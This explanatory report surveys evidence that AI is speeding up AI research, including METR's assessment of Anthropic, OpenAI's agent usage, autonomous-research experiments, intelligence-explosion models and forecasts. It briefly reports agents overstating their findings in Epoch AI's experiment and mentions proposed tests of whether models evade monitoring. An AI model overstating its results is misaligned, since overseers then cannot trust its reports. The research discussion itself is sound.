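Having a model rate its own contribution is a weakness, particularly since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A constant bias of this kind would inflate the 26%, but it couldn't produce a rise from under 1% within six months. However, the rise could overstate how quickly Claude improved, because the index counts work only once it crosses a threshold. If a type of task needed a person's help at five points in February, three in May and only supervision in August, Claude's contribution would have grown steadily, but the share of AI-led work would have stayed at zero until August and then jumped. If many tasks were just below the threshold in the spring, a modest improvement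 could have moved them all over it.

The 26% also doesn't mean Claude could replace a quarter of Anthropic's researchers. In AI-led work, a person still decides that the task is worth doing and checks the result. Some of the tasks Claude doesn't lead may matter far more than the ones it does.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic produced all of those figures about itself. The best outside check so far is METR's assessment of November 2026. METR had a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica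 (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
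| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its former progress in one year, while at 1.1 times the pace barely changed. METR offers two explanations for why the 1.4 figure is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores reflected, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide.

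Unreleased models also affect the estimate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit that pattern.

News reports made the finding sound broader than it is. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain. AI models also increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks.

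METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up, it would have been about 1.3 times as fast.

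The first of those figures matches what Kwa's guess implied, which is encouraging, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match could easily be a coincidence. The 80% is also the least certain part of METR's case, because nobody can take AI away from half of Anthropic's teams for a year and compare them with the other half, which would settle it.

Readers can't check much of this themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said the redacted evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of how research was going, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

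Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, since METR had seen the redacted evidence when it settled on "about twice". But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The full version therefore seems unlikely to contain a decisive number.

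METR disclosed two other facts that bear on its reliability. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also depends on companies for access and says that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future.

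METR did criticise how Anthropic reported the speed-up from AI, though. The company's public risk report in August put it at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

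The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published comparable figures in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

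By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

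eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It doesn't mean three extra researchers for each human one, because an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI's other figures suggest that some of the work is useful. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although they also had more compute. Fewer of them ask colleagues for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting noticed attendance falling, and one has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. On the other hand, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in at least once. High-level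 planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote. (That measure probably understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines.)

OpenAI's models can also do much of the work on another model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague instruction. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Post-training a small model mostly means following a known procedure, which is very different from finding a better one.

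Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code, compared with Anthropic's 80%. Google's share is a weaker indication of how much AI research AI does, because Google also maintains a search engine, maps, a phone operating system and many other products.

### Leaving AI to do research alone

The company figures describe people and AI working together. Other researchers have tested what AI can do alone, and the results depend heavily on the kind of research.

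AI is extremely good at improving things that a computer can measure. With each model release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold speed-up is unlikely when training a real model, but a skilled person still needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold on the same task.

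Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a version that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 came second, with 54%. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and the best entries combined techniques similar to published ones.

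*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers chose models that had never seen this method, so the agents could not succeed by remembering it.

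GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the human method had raised a score by 20 points, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it by 3 and Claude Fable 5 by 0.4. The agents also overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models that had prior knowledge of the method did better but still didn't match it.

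This test was hard, perhaps unfairly hard. People published that method because it worked, and they didn't publish the many ideas that failed. If Epoch had given a few good researchers the same budget and told them to invent something equally useful, most would probably have fallen short too. So a score of 15% doesn't mean the model is 15% as good as a human researcher. The overstated reports are harder to excuse, because a company that relied on such agents would have to redo the analysis before trusting any result.

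*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects, using two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The work came from CRUX, a project at Princeton University whose members recorded their own predictions before the runs (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, though they also know best what a good answer would require.

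*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this was a much lower bar than satisfying the people who had already studied the question.

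The best result for independent AI research comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, it gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so it may suit the test better than the underlying problem.

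### Why progress can speed up anyway

METR and Kirgis and colleagues measured different abilities, which partly explains how a company could double its pace with agents that do so badly on their own. METR's doubling is on well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest to train models on. Anthropic could double its progress on these tasks without its models getting much better at choosing a research question or recognising an important result.

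AI can also speed up research without doing all of it. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which a researcher spends two deciding what to try, five writing and fixing code, and three waiting for training runs. If AI cuts the coding to one day, the project takes six days, and research moves about 1.7 times as fast. All the ideas still come from the researcher, and without them the AI would have nothing useful to build.

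Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because its product is good at fixing things, but the view fits the evidence fairly well. Claude Fable 5 got most of the way to the human record by combining familiar techniques, but made almost no further progress once it needed a new one.

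A little human help can also make a very large difference, so a project can fail without it even when AI does nearly all the work. If a project has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish correctly in about 35% of attempts. If a person notices and corrects four out of five mistakes, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole project about 82% of the time. The person might spend only minutes on it. Lim and her colleagues found that a single instruction partway through raised an agent's post-training score by up to 17 points, and OpenAI's figures on intervention are consistent with this.

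This arrangement is limited by how much people can check. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It now has Claude review every proposed change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

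How long people will keep that role depends on whether models' judgement improves, which Anthropic has tried to measure. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's next step. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, always taking Claude's advice would usually give a team a worse next step, unless more than two-thirds of the team's own decisions were bad.

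## Could AI progress speed itself up?

The speed-up at Anthropic could make progress keep accelerating, or it could fade as the easy ideas run out. Some published estimates imply the first outcome and others the second. Most researchers who have estimated the probability of runaway acceleration put it at around 50%, and the most serious obstacle they discuss is the computing power that experiments need.

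### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could build a successor better than itself. He called the runaway progress that would follow an "intelligence explosion" and had no doubt that it would carry machines well beyond people.

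Even if every machine could design a better one, progress would slow down if each improvement took longer to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes full automation of AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and all other outside inputs stay the same. Full automation doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which is a demanding test because AI companies have so far kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips every year.

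### When improvement runs away

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the difference with an invented example. An AI system doing research writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two of these AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. Each doubling needs more papers than the last because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

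| Doubling | Papers needed (slowing) | Time | Papers needed (speeding up) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the workforce can't keep up, because it only doubles. If the number of papers rises by only half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop the doublings before then, but nobody knows how much sooner.

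Economists write the same idea as an equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do when running it. Let L be research labour and C the compute available for experiments. Then

growth rate of A = k × L^a × C^c × A^(−b)

The exponent a is the return to labour, c is the return to experiment compute, and b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves. The constant k sets the overall pace.

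Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. C is then fixed. L rises in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^a × A^(−b) = A^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. With the two values exchanged, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.2), a fall of about 13%. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

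| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = b | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, so even the slowest case is a large improvement by the standards of most technologies. The cases also look very similar at first. With today's rough measures of progress, a company would have to tell whether its second doubling took 5.2 months or 6.9. By the time the difference was obvious, the software could have doubled several more times.

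### Estimates of the returns to research

Much of the literature combines the two exponents into one number, r, the returns to software research. In the equation above, r is a/b, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm in computer science became about 28% more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4.

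Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most estimates of r are above 1, but none comes from the large language models that would do the research in practice. A preliminary Epoch analysis suggested that r for those models was at least as high as for image recognition. Counting researchers is also a crude measure of effort. Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates upwards for improvements that efficiency measures miss, such as new abilities, and got a best guess of 1 to 4.

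They then cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips was growing throughout the past progress. A cut of about half is reasonable because, under the equation, r halves if labour and compute matter equally and only labour keeps growing. They gave a 30–60% probability that AI able to automate all AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress with no additional hardware.

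In a model by Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, the result depends on r and the starting speed. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, each later doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, extends the model to include the distance to the ultimate limits of software and the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Lifland and colleagues applied a simple version of Davidson's model in November 2026 and estimated that superintelligence would take about a year, if a software-only explosion happens at all.

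How far AI is from the limits is mostly guesswork. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, and they expected the first fully automated researchers to need far more than 10^26 operations of training, which would leave a lot of room for improvement before AI learned as efficiently as a person. If 10^26 turns out to be enough, that room is only a factor of 100, or fewer than seven doublings. But AI could also improve beyond that point, since nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

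Using a single r also means treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore uses two returns, one for efficiency (how much research a chip does on tasks AI can already perform) and one for capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform). An explosion needs both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks.

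His central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which is just above the threshold. The uncertainty ranges are very wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of that progress, which AI companies could measure and publish.

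Cunningham and colleagues are less optimistic about the loop's current strength. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, but they say the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Both pieces were published in September 2026, two months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

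### What a doubling implies about labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to show that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour.

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its software uses that compute. AI has sped up only the software. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If it supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.
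2. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

She compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes. That would help more than nine extra colleagues, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

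Her figure is far above the uplift of 2.5 that Kwa estimated for coding agents. Timing explains part of the difference, since Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026. Cotra's first step also reveals a difference between Kwa's guess and METR's result, which had appeared to agree. An uplift of 2.5 makes software research about 1.7 times as fast. If training compute supplies the other half of progress, progress as a whole becomes only about 1.35 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 times that METR's figures imply. Starting Cotra's calculation from 1.7 instead of 2 gives a labour speed-up of roughly 4 to 6 before her third step.

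The calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is probably wrong, because a company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments comes from a separate budget.

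The effect on Cotra's answer is large. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute followed its old trend, labour must have sped up 5.3 times. If Anthropic also had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, labour need only have sped up 3 times. The tenfold figure is therefore quite sensitive to these assumptions, although even a threefold speedup would be a very large change in how fast people work.

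In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's result made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed, and the other two only slightly stronger. He considers an explosion more likely than before but writes that "it could still go either way". His main remaining doubt is about compute.

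### Experiments need chips

Even with better software, researchers have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, a company with ten million AI researchers and the same number of chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. In the equation, a would fall towards zero as labour became abundant, and the feedback loop would stall however clever the researchers were.

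This depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes, so that more of one can make up for a lack of the other, or complements, so that each is useless without the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounts for how large the leading AI models have become, so the data evidently can't settle the question.

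Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With abundant AI labour, labs could catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from each result. And some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolds, need little compute.

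The first reply works only if useful experiments stay small. If the best models keep growing and ideas have to be tested at nearly full size, larger experiments will use up the compute that better algorithms save. Many algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning that they help large models much more than small ones, which is some evidence for this worry. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in one with 100,000 times as much compute. A company that scaled up its training after discovering the technique would credit the whole fourfold gain to its researchers, and the resulting estimate of r would be too high for a world with fixed hardware.

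Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier, and training runs don't grow that much in between. In another of his invented examples, the measured gain is about 3.3 times, but would have been 2.5 times at constant compute. That seems a fair reply for a single step. But r may be as low as 1.07, so even a small correction could bring it below 1.

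Anthropic published some of the most direct evidence on compute on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, much less than outsiders had typically estimated. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, although it covers only "most" of the models, and the largest, such as Mythos Preview, may have used more.

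Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. OpenAI evidently got large gains from training after pretraining, without a better pretrained model.

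This counts against the idea that AI can improve only through ever larger training runs. It is much weaker evidence about experiments, because the figure of 10^26 covers only the training of finished models, not the trial runs that taught Anthropic how to train them with so little compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR's result is slightly more informative about experiments. Davidson points out that it counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more chips, but doesn't test the milder view that compute limits progress to several times today's pace. That milder limit seems quite plausible, and it would allow a few years of very fast progress without an explosion.

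### The tasks that AI can't do

Even with unlimited chips, a single step that only people can do might hold up the rest. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and people move all their time to the remaining 10%. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, total output rises tenfold, but no further.

The limit is much looser if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. In Tadepalli's model, the most research that people and unlimited AI could produce together is

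(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people produce alone, where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily tasks replace each other. With σ = 0, meaning fixed proportions, 90% automation gives the tenfold limit. With σ = 0.61, the value he uses, it gives a limit of about 370 times. A modest disagreement about σ therefore matters more than whether AI can do 90% or 95% of the work.

Either way, the limit keeps rising only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. Tadepalli estimates that it shrinks fast enough, based on METR's time horizons, which cover mostly clean software tasks. The last tasks to automate will probably be the ones those horizons represent worst, such as choosing a research question or noticing that a result is wrong. His 3.45 for capability may well be too high for this reason, which would make it a weak point along with efficiency.

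The evidence on judgement is mixed. In the typical AI Futures Project simulation that matches METR's result, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. But agents did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. Cheap labour could replace some judgement, because a team that can try a hundred ideas doesn't need to guess the best one. However, that takes a hundred experiments, so it would help least if compute is scarce.

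Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility of an explosion in narrow abilities only. AI could get rapidly better at optimising AI training without getting much better at medicine, law or management. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI, so it could run for some time before it had much effect on the wider economy.

### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model can take months, and a new generation can't start work before its training ends. If every generation took two months, there would be only six a year, however good the researchers were.

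Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, because 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Davidson separately estimates that retraining would make the time from full automation to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

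These replies show that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But any gain a company uses to shorten training can't also go toward a better model, which lowers the effective r. An r of 3 leaves plenty of room for that reduction, but if r is 1.07, shorter runs might eliminate the whole margin above 1.

### Slowing the loop on purpose

The models above assume that companies press ahead, but some of the companies' leaders are considering whether they should. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

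Kaplan published his figures in response. He agrees that companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" but considers loss a poor basis for a limit. A cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. It could also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the cap with an index of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors work inside the companies to check all three.

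Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. In the equation, this would delay the effect of a rise in A on L. In late November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improvement. Six weeks is short compared with a doubling time of six months, but it is most of the 1.7 months the tenth doubling takes in the faster case above.

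## How soon do forecasters now expect AI to surpass humans?

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI will surpass humans range from 2027 to the 2050s. The earliest dates come mainly from people who follow AI research closely, such as the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. They revised their views in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The latest dates come from the experts on the LEAP panel, who answered in the spring, before METR's estimate.

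| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolations and a simulation |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolations and a simulation |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Paul Christiano, November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Judgement |
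| Dwarkesh Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | Analogy with mathematics |
| Ege Erdil, November | Runaway progress from software alone | 10–20% within three years | Judgement |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |
| Metaculus users, by October | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 | Combined forecasts |
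| Metaculus users, by October | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 | Combined forecasts |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | AGI in non-physical work | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Survey |
| LEAP experts, April–May | AGI in non-physical work | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Survey |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that AI companies don't deliberately slow down.

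### What the dates refer to

A company has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a system might be useless for other work, such as running a hospital, whereas TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

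Definitions don't explain the whole gap. TED-AI requires more skill than LEAP's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a roughly even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, more than twenty years before the LEAP experts' date. LEAP's cost limit might explain a few of those years, but hardly twenty.

The LEAP experts' overall forecast for AGI is also later than 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. Their dates assume it arrives by then, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers. With a 20% chance by 2039, a typical panellist doesn't rule out AGI fairly soon.

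The medians on Metaculus don't fit together well. Its users expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. One reason is that only 357 people answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Another is that the general AI question includes a robotics test, which a system could fail and still count as superintelligent. The ranges are wide in any case, running from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

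Some forecasts don't define what they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without explaining what would count as AGI. Of the review's predictions for the previous year, two came true, five partly came true and three did not.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, less than three months later, every co-author expected one in 2027, and the biggest single reason was METR's estimate.

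METR's figures imply that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The group's own simulation had not seen this coming. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. Meanwhile they forecast the arrival of a SAR in several other ways:

| Method | Predicted date for a SAR |
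|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
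| Run the simulation and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In the uplift method, an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' productivity, so the group's August version tracked how fast the excess over 1 doubles. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as productive and the excess doubles every six months. The uplift would then rise from 1.5 to 2, 3, 5 and, after two years, 9. If staff had exaggerated and the uplift actually started at 1.25, it would reach each level only six months later. But if the excess took nine months to double, the uplift would take three years to reach 9. Some exaggeration by staff therefore changes the forecast only a little, but exaggeration that has grown over time matters much more, because it makes the excess seem to double faster than it does.

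The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, the group had to discard more than 96% of its simulated futures. In those that remained, AI's research taste was typically so good by September 2026 that progress was also very fast after November. If something the simulation leaves out caused the real speed-up, the group kept the wrong runs. The date also moved later when the group required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

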